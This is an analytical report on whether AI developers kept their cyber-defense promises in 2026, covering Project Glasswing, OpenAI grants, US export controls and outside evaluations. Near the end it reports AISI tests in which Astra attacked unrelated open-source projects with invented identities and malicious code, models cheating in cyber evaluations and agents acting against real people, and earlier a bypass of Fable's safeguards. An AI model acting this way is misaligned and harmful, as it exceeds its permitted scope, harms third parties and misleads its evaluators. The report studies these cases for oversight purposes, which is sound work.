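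In the same announcement, Anthropic also promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in the future. To check this, outsiders would need a list of those packages and the date of each scan.

### The Glasswing report

Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days, by July 6. On May 22, halfway through that period, it published an update with totals for flaws found, patch counts for the open-source scan and some signs of partners' progress. For example, the latest Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. But Anthropic gave the number of flaws fixed for only one partner, Mozilla.

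Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic's usual disclosure delays were a reasonable explanation. Under those delays, a report on the July 6 deadline could have described few flaws found after the launch, except those patched at least 45 days earlier, so the deadline was too early for much of the evidence critics wanted.

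A company can keep individual flaws secret and still publish totals. Anthropic could have listed how many flaws each partner had found and fixed, or given totals by industry if partners didn't want to be named. The larger total it published in October came from an incomplete survey of partners.

In the launch post, Anthropic also promised practical recommendations, written with leading security organizations, on subjects such as disclosure, software updates and automated patching. In the May update, it advised companies to patch faster, keep thorough logs and use multi-factor authentication, but acknowledged that this advice was "not new". I wouldn't count this advice as the promised recommendations, because Anthropic did not present it as joint work with other organizations.

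#### The public ledger

Anthropic's public dashboard and ledger add to the report, but only for open-source software. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that they omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Most of the reported flaws were in partners' own software, so the best public record covers the smaller part of the program.

Anthropic said in May that the dashboard would track its progress over time. Garrity found that Anthropic then did not update the ledger until about the start of September, more than three months later. Anthropic added many entries at once, so the ledger's dates don't show when each entry became public.

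The totals also differed in September, when the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws and the ledger marked 202 as fixed. Disclosure delays probably explain some of that gap, but Garrity also found that Anthropic's separate list of CVE entries had 70 items and its main ledger had 82. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) noted a similar mismatch in November. Auditors should record the source page and date of each number, because two of Anthropic's pages can show different numbers on the same day.

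### Counting participants

When Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June, it said they were based in more than 15 countries but did not name them. It counted the organizations it had selected, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access, so some may have started later or not at all.

Some members have identified themselves, including Oxide Computer Company (2026), which announced on July 28 that it was joining. Such announcements show that the program grew, but an outsider would need many of them to confirm 150 new members. Anthropic may have good reasons not to publish a full list, because attackers could use it to guess which systems contain newly discovered flaws. It could still publish the number of organizations with active access each month, by industry.

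The count became harder to follow in October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program, as Todd noted in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The merger fulfilled a promise Anthropic had made about six and a half weeks earlier, in August, to offer Mythos to more vetted defenders. But Glasswing members now share a tier with new applicants, so a total for that tier wouldn't show how many organizations came through Glasswing.

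OpenAI's numbers are less precise. In its April plan for Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI gave the number of individuals only as "thousands", which could mean 2,000 or 9,000, and it set no date for reaching either.

According to TechInformed, OpenAI also planned to reach hospitals, school districts and water utilities through intermediaries, such as companies that manage security for smaller organizations. This is a sensible way to help organizations that can't run a cyber model themselves, but it makes participants harder to count. A security company with 300 customers could count as one participant or as 301, and some of those customers might never receive any work done with the model. OpenAI should report how many organizations received such work, separately from how many intermediaries it approved.

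### OpenAI's grants and free scans

OpenAI started its cybersecurity grant program in 2023 with a $1 million fund, which it planned to give out in increments of $10,000 as API credits, direct funding or similar support. In *Security on the path to AGI* (2025), it reported funding 28 research projects. This is evidence that the program operated, but it doesn't establish how much of the $1 million OpenAI paid out. The total would be $280,000 if each project received one increment, while spending the whole fund would mean an average of about $36,000 per project.

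In February 2026, OpenAI changed the program's purpose when it promised the $10 million in credits, ten times the earlier sum. Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program* reproduces a note in which OpenAI said the program would now focus on large-scale use of its models. An audit should count the two sums separately, because a combined total would mix some money that recipients could spend anywhere with credits they could spend only on OpenAI's models.

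OpenAI's February announcement invited applications but named no recipients and set no deadline for granting the credits. About ten weeks later, OpenAI named Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits as the four initial recipients. Semgrep (2026) confirmed that it was one of the four. Socket also confirmed its grant and said it uses OpenAI's models to detect malicious open-source packages. These confirmations are useful because either company could have contradicted OpenAI.

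They don't show how much each company received or used. Socket's work may protect many programmers from bad packages, but that is a different benefit from repairing flaws in good ones. During a later audit under an OpenAI program, Calif showed how dangerous one of the PHP flaws was. If the grant paid for that audit, this finding is the best result so far that anyone could credit to the $10 million. Calif or OpenAI could settle this by saying which credits Calif used.

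OpenAI's promise of free scans is its hardest to judge. TechInformed noted that OpenAI introduced Aardvark, an AI agent that searches code for flaws, in late 2025. OpenAI planned to scan selected noncommercial open-source projects for free, but did not say how many or for how long. The maintainer of radare2 wrote that OpenAI had scanned that project by early 2026, so at least one volunteer project benefited. That doesn't show how many others did, or whether the scan was part of the Aardvark offer.

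In March 2026, OpenAI renamed the tool to Codex Security and opened it to paying ChatGPT customers, with the first month free. That month was a customer trial, so it shouldn't count toward the promise to open-source projects. A fair audit would ask OpenAI how many projects it scanned for free each quarter, before and after the renaming.

### Google's papers and the CodeMender preview

When Popa and Flynn introduced CodeMender in October 2025, they hoped to release it as a tool for all software developers but gave no date. Google opened a preview to cloud customers in July 2026, about nine and a half months later. This is progress, since outside companies can now use the agent on their own code, but it is not yet available to all developers.

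The restricted version that runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber is further from that goal. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel wrote only that Google planned to expand access to it "over time". They were more specific about another feature, promising support for other companies' models later in 2026. Anyone can check this at the end of the year by seeing which models the product offers.

Popa and Flynn also expected to publish technical papers and reports "in the coming months". They gave no titles or number of papers, so it is hard to decide what would count. Google's July 2026 account of connecting CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz explains some of its methods, so Google could reasonably call it a report, even though it gives no acceptance figures. A promise to publish CodeMender's acceptance rate by a particular month would have been clearer.

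### Credits that return to the developer

Anthropic and OpenAI made their largest promises in credits for their own models. A credit costs the developer less than its face value if the developer charges more for use of the model than it spends running it. For example, if a dollar's worth of use cost 40 cents to provide, a fully used $100 million program would cost the developer $40 million. If participants later bought another $80 million of use, the developer would earn $48 million above its running costs, more than it spent on the program.

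Anthropic planned Glasswing from the start as free use followed by paid use. It disclosed the later prices at launch, so it did not mislead partners. But a partner that had built its security work around Mythos would have a strong reason to keep paying.

Credits had one advantage over cash here. Mythos Preview was not on general sale, so an outside organization with $1 million in cash could not simply have bought access. But an organization can't use credits to pay someone to review a report or test a patch. Anthropic's April donations and its two credit programs total $139 million, of which only the $4 million in donations, about 3%, was cash. At an assumed cost of $150,000 a year per reviewer, $4 million would pay about 27 people for a year. Reviewers are scarce in open-source software, so spending that money on them could well produce more fixes per dollar than additional scanning.

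In February 2026, Anthropic invited open-source maintainers to apply for free access to Claude Code Security, a scanning tool then in preview. By August, business customers could run scans with Mythos 5 in Claude Security at the usual charge for tokens. This paid service for businesses doesn't show that Anthropic withdrew the free offer to maintainers. An auditor would need to check whether maintainers could still get free access, and to which model.

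### Promises without names or end dates

If a developer doesn't publish a list of recipients, outsiders don't know whom to ask whether the promised support arrived. The developer may also count the same support twice. For example, Trail of Bits received an OpenAI grant and later worked with OpenAI on Patch the Planet. If OpenAI reported spending on both programs, readers would need to know whether the grant's credits had paid for any of the later work.

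A missing end date also lets the developer say that the rest is still to come. If OpenAI had granted $3 million of its $10 million by December 2026, nobody could call the other $7 million late. Anthropic's credits last for a "research preview", but its launch post gave no end date for the preview, and Mythos Preview has since had several successors. The words "up to" also mean that even a small total would fulfill the promise.

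Developers can fairly reply that they don't know in advance how many credits good applicants will need, and that a strict spending deadline might encourage waste. They could instead set a date for reporting what has been spent, without having to spend everything by then. Every six months, for example, Anthropic could publish the value of credits granted, used and expired, so that readers would know how much of a $100 million promise had been used. It could keep sensitive recipients anonymous and let an outside accountant check the names.

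## Government intervention in access decisions

Governments sometimes prevent developers from providing the access they promised. In June 2026, members of Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 three days after its release, when the US government placed export controls on it and Fable 5. Later that month, officials asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. They also reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its launch in September.

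### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic had involved the government before releasing the two models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and the UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials of the release date several times and that they had not objected.

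Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already strained. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cited a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. The company named in news reports denied any such ties. Before Fable came out, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government networks, was already pushing for emergency export controls.

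Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it and said he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before it gave either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

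The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a single technique. An administration official told Axios that they had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable, and another source accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness".

The order was a poor fit for the problem Amazon had reported. The weakness was in Fable's safeguards, but Mythos 5 partners already had the cyber safeguards lifted, so they didn't need a way around them. The order also restricted access by nationality, which barred vetted British defenders but not American criminals. Fear of Chinese access, which Fortune (2026) listed among the reported reasons, better explains why the order included Mythos.

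### What defenders lost and attackers might have gained

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter urging the government to lift the controls. They warned that it was dangerous to take the best capabilities from defenders while adversaries were advancing rapidly (quoted in Kahn, 2026). Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She argued that the researchers had got Fable to do ordinary defensive work, and that blocking such work would only make the model less useful for defense.

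Officials maintained that the technique unlocked dangerous capabilities. Finding flaws is useful for attack as well as defense, so weak safeguards would give attackers the same help as defenders. Anthropic had cited Fable's safeguards as the main justification for its public release, and Amazon had bypassed them within two days, so officials also had reason to wonder what else might get past them.

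The main factual dispute was whether Fable had given attackers anything new. Anthropic concluded that it had not, because weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, but every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the suspension did not keep this particular help from attackers.

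The signatories weakened their case by writing that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If that was true, defenders could switch to another model and lose little. Anthropic was more consistent. It held that other models could match what Amazon had got from Fable, but none could match Mythos 5 with its safeguards lifted. On that view, suspending Fable did little for security, while suspending Mythos deprived defenders of their best tool.

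Even so, the suspension probably delayed few open-source repairs, because maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. It probably did more harm to partners repairing their own code.

The administration also argued for giving defenders a head start. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration so it could make sure national security agencies had strengthened their defenses. That could justify a short delay before a public release, but it is a weaker reason to take a model away from vetted companies that were repairing their own systems.

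Anthropic's warnings that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly also made the order easier to defend. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quoted the security researcher Peter Girnus: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." When a developer cites a model's power as a reason to give it to defenders, a government can cite the same power as a reason to restrict it.

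### How access returned

By June 14, Anthropic had sent senior technical staff to Washington. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), an unnamed US official said that the government had run its own tests and that both the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic then made more changes.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026).

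| Users | Model | Time without access |
|---|---|---|
| Selected US operators of critical infrastructure | Mythos 5 | June 12 until approval on June 26 |
| The public, in the US and abroad | Fable 5 | June 12 to July 1 |
| Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | From June 12; Anthropic was still discussing their return with the government on June 30 |

American defenders of critical systems therefore got access first, which is a reasonable priority for the US government. But flaws in widely used software affect every country, and some foreign partners may have waited longer for Mythos than the general public waited for Fable.

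#### The new classifier

Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for its new classifier covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would stop a different one. Repeated attempts could also succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic replies that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Repeated attempts would also give its monitors more chances to notice.

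The classifier could block many legitimate users even if it rarely makes mistakes, because most programmers are harmless. Suppose Fable receives 10,000 harmless coding requests for every request that uses the technique. If the classifier wrongly blocks an extra 1% of the harmless requests, it blocks about 100 of them for each misuse it stops. Anthropic did not publish the real rate, so readers can't calculate the actual ratio.

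Anthropic also reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it included no test results. The praise for the old safeguards is surprising because the government had just kept Fable offline over a weakness in them. CAISI may have considered them strong overall while still wanting Anthropic to fix this weakness. A published CAISI assessment could settle the question.

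Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed on how serious such a weakness must be before a government should act. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- how far the technique takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn the result into an attack
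- how easily someone could discover or obtain it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. It might score high on the last criterion, since Anthropic called the technique relatively simple. The two sides could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about the danger, unless the final scale specifies how to weigh the criteria.

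### Government reviews of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

On June 25, while Anthropic's models were still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to initially limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and said officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

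OpenAI agreed. Quartz (2026) reported that the first release would go to 20 partners and that the government was approving each one individually. OpenAI's executives could not explain how officials chose. They told WIRED that the company sent the government a list and got feedback on it (WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*).

OpenAI complied with the process but cited the needs of defenders in objecting to it. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that such reviews should not become the long-term default because they keep the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. It also described Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, as better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably completing attacks. The post's cyber results mostly concern exploits. They offer some evidence that Sol could not reliably complete attacks, but they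 don't measure how much it helped people fix flaws.

CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced that it would release the model publicly on July 9, which was 13 days after the limited preview began. OpenAI described its first 20 partners only as trusted, so the delay may not have given defenders a head start. Google later gave selected defenders the same 13-day lead with Gemini 4 Carbon.

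Officials and companies disagree about whether this was an approval process. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a White House official's reply that "no such permission is required or granted". The official pointed to a June 2 executive order that bars mandatory licensing of AI models. The order instead provides for voluntary government access up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Fortune (2026).

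A developer would have found it hard to refuse so soon after the government had forced a competitor's models offline, but the government's legal power to insist was less certain. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the policy group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order against Anthropic was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed export controls for models that people use over the internet.

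Much less is public about the review of Astra. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed the model and called the process voluntary and productive. He did not say what officials had asked for or concluded, and OpenAI's post about Astra's safeguards does not mention the review. The White House does not plan to publish the framework it uses.

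OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organizations in its Daybreak program, and paying customers were due to get access within days (Axios, *Welcome to the AGI era*, 2026). OpenAI had already announced its own limits on Astra's cyber capabilities, so outsiders can't tell whether the government changed anyone's access.

In the Anthropic and GPT-5.6 cases, officials focused on what a model could do for an attacker and whether its safeguards would hold. None of the officials quoted by Axios or Fortune estimated how many repairs a restriction would delay. The public learned about the government's tests mainly from the developers and unnamed sources. If officials published which safeguards they had tested and the conditions for lifting a restriction, defenders could at least plan for it.

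### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so software makers can't remove them with an ordinary patch, and organizations have to switch to different cryptographic methods. The companies said that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share these weaknesses, and that the public faces no immediate threat.

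Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the discoveries first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the affected methods, their own techniques, and the exact discovery dates. They justified this by arguing that "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act".

Defenders may have little time to prepare. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months here, as they do in cyber capability, a model that can find these weaknesses could be available to outsiders between about April and July 2027. The lead may well be longer, because the companies used unreleased models and mathematical skill may spread at a different rate. But most organizations would struggle to replace their cryptography in seven months.

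Some of the damage is also beyond repair, because switching encryption methods protects new messages but not copies already stored. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later.

#### What officials made public

The government published its warnings three days before the companies' statement. On December 2, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their switch and warned of a "significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other offices declared that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", *Feds* reported (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Both statements can be true if the danger is serious but not imminent. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even security experts struggled to judge how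 severe the danger was.

British officials confirmed that the discovery exists, so outsiders don't have to rely only on the companies and the US government. But secrecy about which methods are affected makes repair harder, because an organization that can't replace everything at once doesn't know where to start. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two very common families of methods, was affected. If officials named the methods, defenders could set priorities, but attackers would also know where to look.

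Another drawback of telling the US government first is that the NSA, which protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, could gain from a flaw that others haven't fixed. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws or keep them for intelligence work. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, considers that process unbalanced and wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to speak.

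Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already halted AI cryptography research at the companies and proposed rules for future work. He argues that such a halt is unwise and won't work. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Yet the companies are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Cryptographers test a method by trying to break it, so these safeguards may block some of the research the companies defend.

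## How outside reviewers have judged the claims

US officials tested several models before release but published few of their results. Other outside reviewers have published much more, but most examined whether a model is dangerous or whether its developer's safeguards and promises are adequate. Very few checked whether a model helps defenders.

Reviewers' access limits what they can check. Those who have only a company's published documents can assess its rules and reasoning, while those with access to the model can measure what it does. Embedded assessors, who work inside the company for a time, may also see how people use the model, which is the most important information for testing defensive benefit.

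### Reviews of published documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed scoring of safety frameworks. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

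The four parts of the score cover how companies identify, analyze and reduce risk, and how they make decisions about it. The main findings include no score for how a company weighs benefits. Every company scored below 25% on defining the maximum risk it will accept. Without a stated limit, readers can't tell whether a company accepted more risk because of a claimed defensive benefit.

Stelling and colleagues checked whether the documents contained commitments, not whether companies kept them. They finished before Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February 2026, so Anthropic's 34% does not reflect its risk-benefit determination.

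Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI policy research organization GovAI, reviewed the version of Anthropic's policy that introduced Risk Reports. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they wrote that their first reaction was negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They became more positive after a closer reading. Risk Reports explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead, and Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that did this in a structured way.

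Williams and Freund's main remaining criticism was that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is "grading its own homework". Anthropic argues that broader outside review isn't yet feasible because no well-established organizations exist to do it. Williams and Freund replied that a commitment to work with such organizations would encourage people to create them. They did not discuss the risk-benefit determination or Anthropic's lack of a method for measuring benefits.

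Outside reviewers noticed that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped all mention of cyber operations without explanation. Earlier versions listed them as a capability under active assessment. Anthropic released version 3.0 on February 24, the same day its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, though the timing may be a coincidence.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts used 37 indicators to grade nine companies in six areas: safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and information sharing. None of the grades measures help to defenders. The highest grade for a safety framework was Anthropic's B-. The highest for risk assessment was a C+, and the panel put OpenAI slightly ahead in that area because of its wider range of tests and outside testers.

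The panel also urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would make it harder for an undisclosed defensive benefit to sway a release decision.

The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause, but GovAI researchers Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise that the company won't follow in practice. The institute and the researchers disagree partly about whether the old promise would have restrained Anthropic at all, since a footnote had always allowed exceptions.

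The index used evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its grades therefore do not cover those models, the export controls or Astra.

### Government tests of attack skill

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested many of the models directly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested whether the model could take over a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

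AISI's tests measured how well Mythos Preview could attack a network, and they were fairly easy in some respects. The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed in attacking a well-defended company. It planned to add defenders to later simulations, which would make the attack tests more realistic, but a test of defense would have to give the model the job of protecting the network.

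AISI wrote that AI could help deliver "game-changing improvements in defence", but the evaluation did not measure this. AISI gave organizations mostly familiar advice: install updates, control access and keep thorough logs.

AISI's first results also understated the capability of the model Anthropic's partners had, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's model had reached a similar level in AISI's tests, which suggested that Glasswing partners had little advantage over other companies. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, an industrial simulation that no earlier model had solved,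 in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the newer version as the one partners had received in April.

AISI's work on open-weight models is more directly useful for judging a head-start claim. Its estimate that these models trail by four to seven months combines two results for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. AISI found that on short tasks testing a single skill, GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, then four months old. On the long simulations, it performed like Opus 4.5, then seven months old. Defenders may therefore have more time to prepare for long, automated break-ins than for attacks that need only one skill, such as exploiting a known flaw.

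The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported AISI's warning that the narrowing gap leaves defenders less time. The gap determines how long a head start could last, but AISI did not test whether defenders use that time well.

CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2, which it judged was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, about level with Opus 4.6 and well behind the strongest closed American models. CAISI's overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is less certain because it is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, all focused on developing exploits.

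More US testing may be happening out of public view. Federal agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for measuring frontier models' abilities, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). If officials use that process to test how much the models help defenders, defenders may never see the results.

Even the attack scores should be read with some caution. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, so evaluators have to check how it succeeded as well as how often.

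### When a defender's agent attacks someone else

AISI's tests of Astra, which OpenAI published in the model's system card, covered alignment and how easily people can monitor the model. The tests revealed a possible drawback of using Astra but did not measure its usefulness for defense.

AISI gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, about 12%, Astra attacked open-source projects that had nothing to do with the exercise. In some cases it invented identities and made helpful contributions to win developers' trust before submitting malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked unrelated projects in 2 of 500 runs.

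Clear instructions almost eliminated the problem in this test. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and AISI did not know how much this affected its behavior. The problem could be less common in real systems, but a model can also treat a real system as a simulation.

During one of AISI's own routine cyber tests, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", and AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other programs depend on. If expert testers can lose control of a model that vetted defenders use, some security teams probably will too. A fair estimate of defensive benefit should subtract the harm from such incidents, because vetting users does not prevent them.

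Another outside test of Astra measured how often its safeguards refused requests, though only in biology. OpenAI reported that SecureBio found the safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they were supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The tradeoff may be worthwhile, but a laboratory that makes 1,000 harmless requests would face about 37 more refusals than with GPT-5.6 Sol. The test doesn't show how many of those refusals would delay useful work.

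AISI came closest to publishing a test of defense in a July 2026 case study. Its engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations, or security mistakes in a system's settings, in AISI's own research platform. This work is defensive because the people who find a mistake can also correct it. But AISI employs specialists in AI and security, so one exercise there is weak evidence of what a hospital or school would gain.

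### Assessors inside the companies

Developers hold most of the records needed to check a defensive claim, including those that show which requests their models refused and what approved users worked on. Until late 2026, outside testers rarely got access to these records.

In June, METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without guardrails and let it see the model's raw reasoning, which is more access than outside testers usually get. But METR (2026) worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post, so readers could not assume it was free to include everything it considered important.

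Outside testers have also had little time. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive the people overseeing them, had three days to test Astra. It saw little misbehavior but did not consider this strong evidence, because the testing period was short and the model often recognized that it was being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model also miss problems that arise earlier, such as the failures that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

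Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that several frontier companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had this access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports themselves.

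OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four organizations. Two of them have described their work in some detail:

- **Apollo Research:** Six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment, that of their successors, or the systems that control them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- **Transluce:** Staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

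The others are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* states the purpose of the whole program as independent evaluation of alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which does not include defensive benefits. This fits OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which defines outside assessments as testing claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations".

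The program could still provide valuable evidence about releases because it covers the safeguards OpenAI relied on in its case for Astra. Trusted access is one of those safeguards, so an assessor might reasonably ask how often approved users misuse a model. Assessing whether those users fix anything would require a separate agreement.

#### Who controls publication

The four assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This improves on METR's June evaluation because readers should at least learn what an assessor could not examine.

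Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's pilot program and its choice of partners, but concluded that it did not fulfill Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. OpenAI presented the program as meeting its commitments under a White House accord, a claim Mowshowitz found plausible. The program could meet those commitments and still fall short of Altman's pledge if the accord required less than he had promised.

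#### How an embedded assessor could test a defensive claim

Apollo Research proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. The same method would suit claims about defensive benefits. Suppose OpenAI claimed that Daybreak users were fixing many of the flaws they found. An assessor could randomly select 400 sessions in which the model reported a flaw and ask the users what happened next. If 60 sessions led to an installed fix, the rate for all such sessions would probably be between 12% and 19%.

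An assessor would also need a comparison group, which OpenAI could create by choosing at random which qualified applicants to admit first.

### What security practitioners and analysts concluded

In June 2026, Epoch AI conducted one of the broadest public reviews of the evidence on Mythos Preview. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into an index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

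The index mostly measures the ability to build exploits. Only one benchmark, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, explicitly concerns defense. It tests whether a model can read reports about attackers and write rules for spotting them in a company's logs. The available result was for the early version of Mythos Preview, not the one partners used. Microsoft was also a Glasswing partner, so it was not a completely disinterested source.

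#### Whether Mythos finds more flaws than older models

Epoch AI was less certain about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. In May, 21 notable organizations disclosed 262% more high- and critical-severity flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits, so they may simply have searched much harder. If spending on searches rose fivefold, for example, they would have found over a quarter fewer flaws per dollar.

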